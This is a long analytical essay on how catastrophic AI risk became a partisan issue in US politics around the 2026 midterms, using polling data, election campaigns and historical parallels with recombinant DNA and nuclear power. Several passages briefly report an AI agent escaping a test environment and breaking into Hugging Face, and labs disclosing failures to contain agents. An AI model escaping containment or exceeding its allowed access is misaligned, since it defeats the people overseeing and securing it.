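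Data centres were therefore a prominent issue, and voters in both parties largely opposed having one nearby. Politicians were more divided. Trump told Americans that they could do without data centres if they wanted to live in "squalor", while many Democrats campaigned against them. Republican candidates had to choose between siding with Trump and siding with local voters, and by election day many had moved away from supporting unrestricted construction.

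### Extinction or electricity bills

In September the argument was mainly about catastrophe, with Coxon, Amodei and Trump openly disputing whether AI could destroy humanity. By November the campaign was mostly about other issues. WilmerHale lists job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots as the AI concerns that candidates of both parties ran on. Opponents of data centres mainly gave local reasons. In the survey researchers' August poll, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% quality of life and 10% utility costs, while 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its makers.

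Politicians often combined these complaints by connecting them to the power of companies. In his victory speech, Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, accused technology bosses of building bunkers for themselves while warning that their own product "risks human extinction". Someone angry about a billionaire's influence could agree with Ossoff without having a view on how likely extinction is. Sanders and Bannon had made a similar connection at the Pro-Human Assembly. Combining the complaints probably helped catastrophic risk reach people who would never have voted on it alone, but it also means that the election results cannot show what voters thought about that risk.

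The party leaders took opposite sides before any AI disaster had killed anyone, so a catastrophic risk can become a party issue without a catastrophe. This weakens the claim that visible injuries make a risk political, but visible harms still contributed. The break-in at Hugging Face came first and made Amodei's warning about rogue agents easier to believe, and data centres had given many voters a reason to distrust the industry before Coxon resigned. But by early September neither had set the parties against each other over extinction. That took warnings from insiders, a costly proposal and a president who blamed the other party.

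How politicians interpret the election may matter more than what voters meant. Broadband Breakfast's *Midterms Could Change the Politics of AI* (2026) reports that Blair Levin, a former federal communications official, said at an October panel that a win for Sherrod Brown in Ohio and a loss for Abbott in Texas could convince politicians that the revolt against AI was real. Brown won and Abbott lost. Casar has called the result the "early tremor" of an AI earthquake in American politics, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*.

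Democrats take over Congress in January 2027, but most of their bills will need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto any that pass. They also disagree about whether to ban superintelligence, make developers liable for harm or start with the modest disclosure rules that California and New York already have. Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, has proposed enforceable safety standards written by NIST, independent audits before a model's release and mandatory incident reporting, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. Trump's accord also relies on independent auditors, and he and Cantwell differ mainly over whether companies should be free to refuse them.

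## What polls show about party division over AI

By mid-September 2026 party leaders had taken opposite sides on whether AI could destroy humanity. Their voters' views had already started to shift, and Republicans used to be the more worried party. Since 2021 the Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Pew counts independents who lean towards a party as members of it.

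| More concerned than excited (%) | All adults | Republicans | Democrats | More worried party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 45 | 31 | Republicans by 14 |
| 2022 | 38 | 45 | 31 | Republicans by 14 |
| 2023 | 52 | 59 | 46 | Republicans by 13 |
| 2024 | 51 | 55 | 46 | Republicans by 9 |
| 2025 | 50 | 50 | 51 | Democrats by 1 |
| 2026 | 52 | 49 | 56 | Democrats by 7 |

The national figure has hardly changed since 2023 because a 10-point fall among Republicans offset a 10-point rise among Democrats. Pew ran its 2026 survey in June, three months before Donald Trump called the danger a hoax, so his posts can't have caused the parties to switch places. Trump had promoted AI since returning to office, however, and those earlier signals might have caused the switch.

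The parties were twice as polarised on this question in 2021 as in 2026. They have swapped positions and are only now starting to move apart again.

Most of the change in concern since 2023 came from liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans. Concern rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans, while it changed little among moderates in both parties. This is what one would expect if committed partisans were taking their views from politicians and commentators. But liberal Democrats may also have been reacting to AI itself, particularly its effect on work. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Democrats who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 58% to 75%, while the Republican share barely changed (70% to 68%). The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reports a June 2026 Reuters/Ipsos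 poll in which 61% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans worried about AI taking a job in their own household.

### The autumn polls

Pew's question is about daily life, so someone could answer it with homework or customer service in mind. Pollsters asked much more about catastrophe after the warnings from Anthropic's staff in September.

For the first poll, Politico's, the London research firm Public First (which shares its name with the campaign network) questioned 2,064 adults online. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% of people on the left and 17% on the right thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that a week later Democrats were far more likely than Republicans to call AI's risks very serious. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) gives the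 results of a poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked about extinction in October, and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports their results.

| Poll (2026) | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico, 13–15 September | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 72% | 61% | 11 |
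| Economist/YouGov, 18–21 September | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, 9–13 October | High risk of human extinction | 40% | 24% | 16 |

The four questions are about different things, so the last column doesn't show that the parties split sharply after Trump's posts and then drew closer again. A person can think AI is developing too fast because of jobs or electricity bills, and a person who thinks extinction is quite likely may still be content with the pace if she fears China more.

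Answer scales matter nearly as much, because the same respondents can look united or mildly divided depending on which answers the analyst counts. In Politico's poll, the party gap is zero if we count only people who think AI will almost certainly destroy humanity. It is 9 points (43% against 34%) if we add those who see a significant risk, and 11 if we also add those who see a moderate one.

The pollsters also define the parties differently. Politico sorted people by their vote in the 2024 presidential election. Pew groups people who lean toward a party with those who identify with it, while the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asks people whether they consider themselves a Republican, a Democrat, an independent "or what". In a hypothetical poll, 30 people call themselves Democrats and 60% of them are worried, while another 15 only lean Democratic and 45% of them are worried. Including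 the leaners would lower the reported share of worried Democrats from 60% to 55%.

Even identical questions would leave a problem of chance. The margin of error for the gap between two parties is

$$M_{gap} = \sqrt{M_D^2 + M_R^2}$$

where M_D and M_R are the margins for Democrats and Republicans. AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 people, with a margin of 2.9 points for the whole sample. If about 850 of them belonged to each party (an assumption), the margin for each party would be about 4.6 points, and for the gap 6.5. A 22-point gap is far too large to be luck. But a change in the gap between two polls of this size has a margin of about 9 points, so the difference between Politico's 11 and ABC's 16 could easily be noise.

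Two YouGov polls from the same week show how much question wording and the choice of which answers to report can change how divided the parties appear. One was the survey behind CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), conducted on 16–18 September, from which CBS concluded that views "don't closely follow age or partisanship". Expectations about jobs mattered more. CBS was describing answers to a set of questions about AI's benefits and dangers, whereas YouGov's 24-point gap comes from the most alarmed answer to a single question.

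Two pollsters who asked nearly the same question got nearly the same result. WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026) describes a Quinnipiac poll in which 85% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans opposed an AI data centre in their community. ABC's figures for a new data centre were 81% and 58%. This similarity makes it more likely that the other party gaps differ because the questions were different, and less likely that opinion was changing from week to week.

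### Danger, speed and trust

Republicans and Democrats are much further apart on whom to trust with AI than on whether it is dangerous or whether to slow it down.

A survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found almost no party difference over whether AI is risky. Between 84% and 87% of Republicans, Democrats and independents thought it posed some risk to society, though that is an easy claim to agree with. The gap appears when the question is about extinction, and it is recent. In May 2023, according to i24NEWS's *Majority of Americans fear AI puts humanity’s future at risk*, 70% of people who had voted for Trump were worried about AI, compared with 60% of Joe Biden's voters. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned that AI could end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share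 of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. So the division grew because liberals became more afraid. A Republican leader couldn't have caused that just by reassuring his own supporters, though he might have alarmed his opponents.

The parties differed more over AI's effect on economic inequality than over extinction. In the ABC poll, 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans saw a high risk that AI would increase inequality, a gap of 30 points, compared with 16 for extinction. As with bias, many respondents probably drew on views from an older political dispute. The gap was 13 points on whether people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI, an issue with no such history, and majorities of both parties saw a high risk.

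Most voters who think AI is likely to cause human extinction don't consider it a top issue. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters that finished in early June. In it, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. 25% of voters thought extinction was likely but didn't name AI, so only about 2 in every 27 voters who expected extinction named it. The poll predates the break-in at Hugging Face and the September warnings, so voters may now consider AI more important.

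Slowing AI down is fairly popular in both parties. In Politico's poll, 58% of the left and 44% of the right wanted to pause AI development, and only 40% of the right wanted it to continue unabated. ABC found that 80% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought the federal government was not doing enough to regulate AI. The Republican leaders who wanted companies to police themselves therefore disagreed with about half of their own supporters.

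Support for restricting AI development depends on how drastic the proposal sounds. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered four options for the pace of development. Thirty per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Together, 77% wanted some restraint, compared with 48% who supported a pause in Politico's poll, which had no option between pausing and carrying on. Quinnipiac also found that 86% would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

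About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government, with similar shares in both parties. This is almost purely a valence issue, since hardly anybody wants AI out of human control. Respondents divided by party over goals that might conflict with human control. Republicans gave more weight to economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats to limiting environmental damage.

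Questions that name a politician produce much larger gaps, and the answers mostly reflect which politician people like. In the ABC poll, 92% of Democrats disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, while 80% of Republicans who identified with his MAGA movement and 49% of other Republicans approved. MAGA supporters made up about six in ten Republicans, so roughly 68% of the party approved, some 60 points more than among Democrats. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey taken when Trump was running against Kamala Harris, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would handle AI regulation better than he would. This 65-point gap was the smallest of any issue in the survey; the gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points.

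Neither party has persuaded many people that it would handle AI well. When AP-NORC asked which party would do a better job, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% chose the Republicans, and 39% trusted neither. Only about half of the people who identify with each party chose their own, according to an AP story carried by Boston 25 News. In ABC's October poll, the Democrats led 26% to 19% after being roughly tied with the Republicans in April, but 49% trusted neither party.

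### Worry and who holds power

In every year of Pew's series, the party that did not hold the White House was more worried, though only by a point in 2025. Jason Jeffrey Jones, a sociologist at Stony Brook University, raised a similar possibility about his own data. *Support for AI Development* (Jones 2026) uses an automated survey that has asked 11 Americans every day since April 2024 how far they agree, on a scale from −3 to +3, with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence". By the end of May 2026 it had 8,551 respondents.

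Average support fell from 0.99 in the first 30 days to 0.46 in the last 30. Jones estimates that support rose until about 18 April 2025 and has since fallen by almost one scale point per year. Republican support overtook Democratic support in December 2024, the month after Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress, and has stayed higher. Jones suggests that people may support a powerful new technology more when their own party runs the government.

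Jones's respondents come from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, so they are not a random sample of Americans. This affects estimates of the level of support more than estimates of when the parties diverged, provided the same sorts of people kept signing up. A more serious problem is that control of the White House switched parties only once during each survey series, Jones's and Pew's. Anything else that changed around the same time could explain the pattern equally well, including Elon Musk's alliance with Trump and the technology industry's efforts to win favor with the new administration.

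Pew found another sign that people judge AI policy by who is in charge. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that in a March 2025 survey, two months into Trump's term, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. For the European Union, the figures were 33% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats. The parties were about equally worried about AI at the time.

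Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, collected 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026 and used a language model to find and classify those about AI and work. After allowing for party family, country and year, they found that governing parties were more likely to call AI an opportunity and opposition parties more likely to call it a threat. This supports Jones's suggestion, although governing parties have a reason to be positive that voters lack, because they have to defend their own record.

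Positions also differed by ideology. Conservative, liberal and Christian-democratic parties mostly wanted to promote AI, while the radical left most clearly favored restricting it. The radical right sided with the mainstream right, even though other research links its support to workers whose jobs could be automated. In the United States, by contrast, Steve Bannon and Josh Hawley have made the threat to workers and families a populist cause. Across the 33 parliaments, 55.2% of the proposed responses involved encouraging or investing in AI, 21.8% regulating or restricting it, 20.6% training, and only 2.3% compensating people who lose out. AI accounted for less than 1% of speeches even in 2026, and the study doesn't cover catastrophic risk.

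Left and right seem to matter much less among ordinary citizens. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Respondents compared pairs of invented regulatory proposals that differed in whether they favoured safety or innovation, whether they put governments or companies in charge, and whether the rules would be national or international. They were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that favoured safety, an effect about four times as large as either of the others. Their support for regulation and the kind they preferred varied with how risky they thought AI was, but not with their left–right ideology.

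The result on ideology pools seven countries where "left" and "right" mean different things, so the average could hide a division among Americans. The proposals also carried no party labels, so the survey is good evidence of what people prefer before politicians tell them which side a proposal belongs to, but weak evidence of what happens afterwards.

### Isolating the effect of an elite cue

None of these polls can show whether Trump's posts of 14 September changed anybody's mind. Researchers would need to ask the same people the same question before and after the posts, then check whether Republicans' answers changed faster than they had been changing already. The Annenberg centre has the "before" half of such a record. Its topline report of August 2026 gives answers by party to questions it asked in February–March and again in June–July, with about 1,300 adults each time. A later wave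 with the same questions would show whether the trend changed after the posts.

Politico's interviews ran from the day before the posts to the day after, so its raw data might allow a comparison of Republicans who answered on 13 September with those who answered on 15 September. But people who reply to a survey on the first day may differ from those who reply on the third. Dario Amodei had also published his call for a slowdown that weekend, so Republicans who grew more or less worried could have been responding to him rather than to the posts.

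Democrats make a poor comparison group, because a post that reassures Trump's supporters may alarm his opponents. If the gap between the parties widened, researchers would have to report how far each party moved and in which direction. Comparing MAGA Republicans with other Republicans is also a problem, because people who identify with MAGA already tended to agree with Trump before he posted anything. It would help to know who had seen the posts, and to include a question on an issue where Trump had given no signal that week, such as chatbots and children. If Republicans became less worried about extinction but not about chatbots, a cue from Trump would be a more plausible explanation than a general change of mood about AI.

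Jones's survey was still running in June 2026 and could in principle date a shift to within weeks, but its sample is small. If a third of his respondents are Republicans, about 110 Republicans answer each month. Assuming their answers have a standard deviation of 1.7 points, their average would need to change by more than about 0.45 points between two months to be distinguishable from chance. That is nearly as large as the fall in Americans' average support over the previous two years. Experiments that show a politician's message to randomly chosen people can detect smaller effects and don't depend on timing, although reading a message in a survey is unlike hearing a president repeat it for weeks.

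## What makes a technical framing hold or fail

A president's posts could take an issue out of experts' hands, but so might known victims, a sudden event or an open disagreement among the experts. An organised group that expects to lose out, a court or council outside the expert bodies, or an older party conflict that politicians connect to the issue might also do it. Businesses may work against all of these by keeping the issue quiet. A technical framing has failed once attention to the issue and participation in it spread well beyond specialists, whether or not the parties then divide over it.

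We can't tell from the AI cases which causes matter, because they happened within a few years of each other and involved many of the same companies and politicians. Two older American disputes, about genetic engineering and nuclear power, are a useful check. In both, specialists were dealing with the risk of a catastrophe before the public took much interest in it.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to another's. Some of them feared that bacteria carrying this recombinant DNA might escape and spread cancer genes or antibiotic resistance. In July 1974 eleven scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford publicly asked their colleagues to put off the riskiest experiments.

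About 150 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how the work could resume. They agreed to match the level of laboratory containment to each experiment's estimated risk. The organisers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering people off the agenda. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the Asilomar approach into guidelines with four levels of containment, P1 to P4.

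That same month, Harvard's plan to build a P3 laboratory came before the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts. The Harvard biologists Ruth Hubbard and George Wald opposed the plan. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, had been quarrelling with Harvard for years, and he held hearings at which eminent scientists contradicted each other in front of residents. In July the council called for a three-month halt to P3 and P4 work and set up a review board made up mostly of residents with no training in the field. After months of hearing both sides, the board recommended letting the research go ahead with a few safeguards beyond NIH's. The council wrote the recommendations into law in February 1977.

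Congress considered several bills that year but passed none. Scientists lobbied against them, the feared accidents didn't happen, and NIH soon relaxed its guidelines. The technical framing failed in Cambridge but mostly held nationally. The hazard was equally hypothetical in both places, so its visibility can't explain the difference.

### Nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island

Until the early 1970s the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted American nuclear power and regulated its safety, with little interference. Local opponents sometimes won, as in 1964, when a California utility dropped plans for a plant near the San Andreas Fault. But most Americans paid little attention to reactor safety.

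The technical framing failed well before the famous accident. In 1971 a federal court ordered the commission to take environmental damage seriously when it licensed plants. The next year the commission opened hearings on whether emergency cooling systems would work, and engineers from its own laboratories admitted doubts. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave its regulatory work to a new agency. In 1976 three engineers resigned from General Electric over reactor safety, much as Jacob Coxon later resigned from Anthropic. Seven states held votes that year on restricting nuclear power, and voters rejected every proposal. In 1977 police arrested more than 1,400 protesters at the site of a planned plant in Seabrook, New Hampshire.

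A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down on 28 March 1979. The governor advised pregnant women and small children living within five miles to leave, and about 140,000 people left the area. Most later studies found no measurable effect on health. The accident still made nuclear power a national issue within days, and by the early 1980s most Americans opposed building more plants. The Democratic platform of 1980 promised to retire reactors as alternatives became available, while Republicans continued to favour nuclear power.

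The accident at Three Mile Island enlarged an existing political conflict, but it did not start the decline in reactor orders. Utilities had ordered dozens of reactors a year in the early 1970s but only a handful a year by 1978, the year before the accident, because costs had risen and demand for electricity was growing more slowly. The accident also led to more technical management. President Carter appointed a commission under a mathematician, John Kemeny, to investigate, and the industry set up its own institute to inspect plants.

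### Victims, real and imagined

Neither Cambridge nor the nuclear protesters of the 1970s could point to anybody hurt by the disaster they feared. This suggests that known victims aren't necessary, but they might still attract attention faster than an argument would.

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) tested this on politicians. In late 2021, the researchers worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 offices of American state legislators, sending each office one of six messages at random. Each message contained a story, expert information or, in the control group, only background on the think tank, and presented AI as a matter of either ethics or technological competition. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a face-recognition error, and another was about competition with China. *In shaping AI policy,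 stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024), the researchers' own summary, explains that a legislator counted as engaged after clicking on the story or fact sheet, or after registering for or attending a webinar.

Compared with the control group, stories raised engagement by 34% and expert information by 28%. These are relative increases, so they can sound bigger than they are. If 3 in 100 offices responded in the control group (an invented figure), about 4 in 100 would respond to either a story or expert information. Ethical messages, the only ones with a named victim, did no better than messages about competition with a rival country, so both are good ways to get a legislator to open an email.

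A message can also get attention without winning support. *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues, 2021) found that stories can make state legislators less supportive of childcare policies.

The public may respond more to nearby harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, while existential risk had the least in every demographic group. Advocacy groups with a practical interest in which message to use helped write the paper. The result fits the last weeks of the 2026 election campaign better than September, when extinction dominated the argument.

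A distant risk can also feel close before it has hurt anyone. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that helps people write stories about their own lives under an imagined future. The program asks about a person's circumstances, writes the opening and suggests the next few words whenever the person pauses. In an experiment with 1,007 Americans, one group used it to write about waiting 14 months for a medical specialist because of cuts to science funding. In a second experiment, with 894 participants, the story was about a cyberattack on satellites. One comparison group read a prepared story on the same general subject, and the other used the program to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

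The effects below are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers spread.

| Effect of writing a personal story | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling close to the issue, against the prepared story | +0.36 | +0.38 |
| Feeling close to the issue, against unrelated writing | +0.80 | +0.90 |
| Support for the policy, against the prepared story | +0.16 | +0.54 |
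| Support for the policy, against unrelated writing | +0.10 (not significant) | +0.67 |

If the answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.36 means the average person who wrote a personal story felt closer to the issue than about 64% of those who read the prepared one. The program made both issues feel closer by nearly the same amount, but it changed opinions much more on satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues think this is because people already had firmer views on science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage. In the control groups, ideology explained 3.9% of the variation in views on science funding, compared with 0.7% for satellites.

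If that explanation is right, making AI catastrophe feel close would have changed more minds before September 2026 than after the party leaders took sides. However, both experiments measured opinions immediately after the task, and neither was about AI risk. Extinction may also be much harder to imagine than a broken card reader. Of the participants who made a substantive complaint about the satellite exercise, 37% found the story implausible, and one called it "a bit too doomsday to be believable".

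Personal stories could also distract from policy. In the science-funding experiment, about 13% of those who described a problem said they had concentrated on their own predicament and lost sight of funding as a policy. Similarly, the Chicago woman's lawsuit turned a grievance about police practice into a private claim. Somebody has to connect the injured person to a decision that a government could change.

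### Sudden events

A focusing event is a sudden, widely noticed event that puts a problem on the political agenda. *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream* (Culpepper, Lee and Shandler, 2026) traces how researchers have disagreed about what counts as one. John Kingdon, who popularised the idea in 1984, included powerful symbols and a politician's personal experience. Thomas Birkland later restricted the term to events that are sudden and uncommon, harm a particular place or community, and become known to policymakers and the public at the same time. The event can do harm itself or reveal the possibility of greater harm later.

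Three Mile Island fits Birkland's definition well, because its main effect was to show what might have happened. The chatbot deaths are a poor fit, because most people heard about Sewell Setzer only when his mother sued, months after he died. Culpepper and colleagues would include more cases, such as corporate scandals, because they think what matters is whether an event concentrates public attention in a way elites can't easily control.

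An experiment in France, Germany, Britain and the United States tested how news coverage of one scandal affects public opinion. After an initial survey, some participants were assigned to read about the Cambridge Analytica affair of 2018, in which a political consultancy misused the data of Facebook users. In all four countries, these readers became more supportive of regulating technology companies and thought the issue more important. They also became angrier, and the analysis suggests that anger explains part of the change. The experiment shows that coverage of an event can have these effects years later. It can't show whether editors will cover the next event or whether legislators will act on the public's anger.

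In their book on corporate scandals, Culpepper and Lee argue that a scandal leads to reform when it combines anger, information clear enough for people to see who is being harmed, and a body of existing opinion, according to California Review of Books' *Billionaire Backlash*. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 met only some of these conditions. Distrust of AI companies was already common, but the victim was another technology company, and an agent escaping from a test environment is hard to picture.

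Specialists can also take over the response to a focusing event. After OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed failures to contain AI agents, LawAI, a legal research group, helped organise a discussion of how policymakers should respond. A member of Congress gave the keynote, followed by a technical presentation from Hugging Face and a panel of experts. The discussion brought the failures to politicians' attention but treated them as a matter for people who understand the systems. Two events that were not accidents, Coxon's resignation and Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown, did more to draw in senior politicians.

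### Experts who disagree in public

In 1975 the sociologist Dorothy Nelkin compared disputes over a nuclear plant on Cayuga Lake in New York and a new runway at Boston's airport. She found that opponents needed their own experts but not stronger evidence than the developers had, because open disagreement made the developers' experts look like one side in a quarrel.

A technical framing is harder to sustain when experts disagree in public. At Asilomar, scientists disagreed mostly among colleagues and left with a common statement. A year later in Cambridge, biologists disagreed at the hearings about whether the P3 laboratory was safe. If they had all called it safe, the council would have found it hard to justify a halt. Doubts about reactor cooling likewise did the most damage to the Atomic Energy Commission when its own engineers expressed them at a hearing.

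Public disagreement among experts isn't enough to make a technical question political, as the debate over AI shows. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio warned that AI could cause human extinction, while Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, dismissed the fear. Governments responded by consulting more experts, including Bengio. A dispute between experts can therefore give officials a reason to wait for better science. It seems to become political when officials have to decide before the experts agree, as Cambridge did when Harvard wanted to start building its recombinant DNA lab.

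Technical descriptions can also calm people without settling anything. For *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), the FrameWorks Institute, a nonprofit that advises campaigners on wording, told Americans in interviews and focus groups that AI is a computer process that finds patterns in data and has no awareness. This reassured some who had feared that AI might take over. FrameWorks welcomes this because it wants people to think about bias instead, but warns that the same description may make AI seem objective and free of error.

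The reassurance isn't well founded either. A program can break into a company's systems without being aware of anything, so the absence of consciousness is little evidence against loss of control. Still, the response suggests how an accurate technical description could reduce concern about catastrophe without anyone arguing that catastrophe is unlikely.

The larger tests were all about bias. FrameWorks Institute surveyed 7,867 American adults in three waves between July 2022 and March 2023. Participants read a short message for at least 30 seconds, except for a control group that read none. Everyone then rated a series of statements.

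- An explanation that people choose the data, write the programs and interpret the results reduced belief that AI doesn't need humans. The two versions lowered it by 4.4% and 6.2% compared with the control group.
- Describing AI as an "echo" of society's biases increased agreement that biased generative AI causes harm by 1.75%. A version that also mentioned the interests of powerful people increased it by 6.5%.
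- Describing AI as an amplifier of bias increased agreement that biased AI causes harm by 3.6% and reduced belief that AI is unbiased by 4.0%.

These effects are small, and some may be due to chance. FrameWorks tested 32 messages in the three waves. If it compared each with the control group on five outcomes, it made 160 comparisons, and about 8 would be significant at the usual 5% level even if no message worked. The charted results cover only beliefs, although the surveys also asked about support for laws. They are modest evidence that a message can undo the impression that software decides by itself, and weaker evidence that doing so leads people to demand a law.

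### Quiet politics

Pepper Culpepper, a political scientist at Oxford, offers the best-known explanation of why issues stay with specialists. In a 2011 book, he argued that organised business has the most influence on issues of low salience, meaning those the public pays little attention to. He called this quiet politics. *Quiet Politics and the power of business* (Morgan and Ibsen, 2021) quotes his summary that "business power goes down as political salience goes up".

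Governments need to understand a complicated industry, and companies have the people who understand it, so officials give companies a central place in writing the rules. Politicians have little reason to intervene because voters aren't watching, and an expert committee can look neutral even when companies chose many of its members. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021) adds that the media are the main counterweight. Reporters can make voters notice an issue, which gives politicians who fear the next election a reason to resist the companies.

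Much of AI policy fits this description, including the EU's standards committees, the voluntary safety frameworks and attempts to override state AI laws. After the Senate removed a ban on such laws from a budget bill, its supporters tried to add a similar provision to the annual defence bill, as LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* describes. Congress nearly always passes the defence bill, and few voters read it.

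Later research corrected the theory. Morgan and Ibsen reviewed case studies from five European countries and concluded that people make an issue salient or keep it quiet, so salience is not a fixed property of the subject. In March 2014, for example, only 13% of British adults named Europe among their top three concerns for the next election. Two years later the country voted to leave the European Union, and the subject dominated its politics. Technical issues are less likely to become salient, but Danish labour negotiations did when opponents and the media told union members what they would lose under a deal.

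Business can also win in public. German banks wanted looser rules on how much capital they had to hold. They persuaded other firms and unions that strict rules would make it harder for small companies to get loans, and then won a public campaign. American AI companies make a similar argument when they say strict rules would help China.

News coverage is one way to make an issue salient. In *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, researchers persuaded 48 mostly small news outlets to publish stories on chosen subjects in randomly chosen weeks. Over the week, the stories added about 13,000 social media posts on the broad policy area, equal to 63% of a normal day's discussion or about 9% of a normal week's. Stories in just a few small outlets produced this increase. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, compared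 about 4.9 million public tweets about AI with 1,477 from members of Congress between 2017 and 2019. Congress tended to follow when the public talked more about AI in general or its economic effects, but not when the public talked about ethics.

Politicians may also have had good reason to leave AI alone. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, ran an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Participants read an invented politician's statement about AI, automation and jobs, or no statement. The optimistic statement promised to promote the technology, the pessimistic one to protect workers from it, and the balanced one to do both. Participants then said whether they would sign one of three matching petitions on Change.org and whether politicians should intervene.

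| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 64% | 45% |
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | No significant change |

Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI changes what people want but makes them less willing to act. This is true of the optimistic and balanced statements, but not clearly of the pessimistic one, which is closest to a warning. A party that wanted to campaign against AI could find the results fairly encouraging, since its message would persuade people without making them less willing to act.

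The statements also reduced polarisation. People moved away from the views they started with, and those who would still sign a petition were more likely to choose the balanced one after reading the optimistic or balanced statement. But each participant read one politician's view, with no party label or opponent, whereas voters in September 2026 heard rival party leaders. A follow-up survey of 2,991 participants about two months later found no lasting effect on policy preferences. Only about 3% of the original sample signed on the website, and the researchers couldn't link those signatures to the statements.

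By late 2026, the largest difficulty for the theory of quiet politics was that businesses were openly taking sides on regulation. Culpepper observes that expert committees are more open to challenge when companies disagree. Amodei asked for regulation, other executives funded a network that opposed most of it, and each side had reason to expose the other. The theory still explains why, despite the public attention, the main federal result before the election was a voluntary accord that let the companies police themselves.

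### Who pays, who decides and which quarrel

An issue can fail to become political because nobody knows who will lose from it. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, a study of 6,056 Americans and Canadians, argues that whether parties can exploit AI will depend on who the public thinks will gain and lose from it. Catastrophic risk could hurt everyone, so no particular group has a reason to organise. The remedies have more obvious losers. SB 1047 caused a bitter fight because developers knew they would have to pay for it. Residents who opposed data centres in 2026 also knew what they could lose, because their own water and electricity were at stake.

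A group with a grievance also needs somewhere to take it, and a forum matters much more when it can block or delay what the group opposes. Harvard's critics could go to a council that could delay a laboratory, and opponents of nuclear plants had courts, licensing hearings and ballots. Before mid-2026, the Senate's hearings on AI gave worried experts an audience but led to no law that could stop a model's release.

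Even powerful political institutions can return an issue to experts. The European Parliament voted on the AI Act, but the Act left a standards committee to decide how much bias is acceptable. Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and asked academics what to do next. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Schiff's earlier study of American policy, found that ethics received a striking amount of attention while the proposed solutions were still left to experts.

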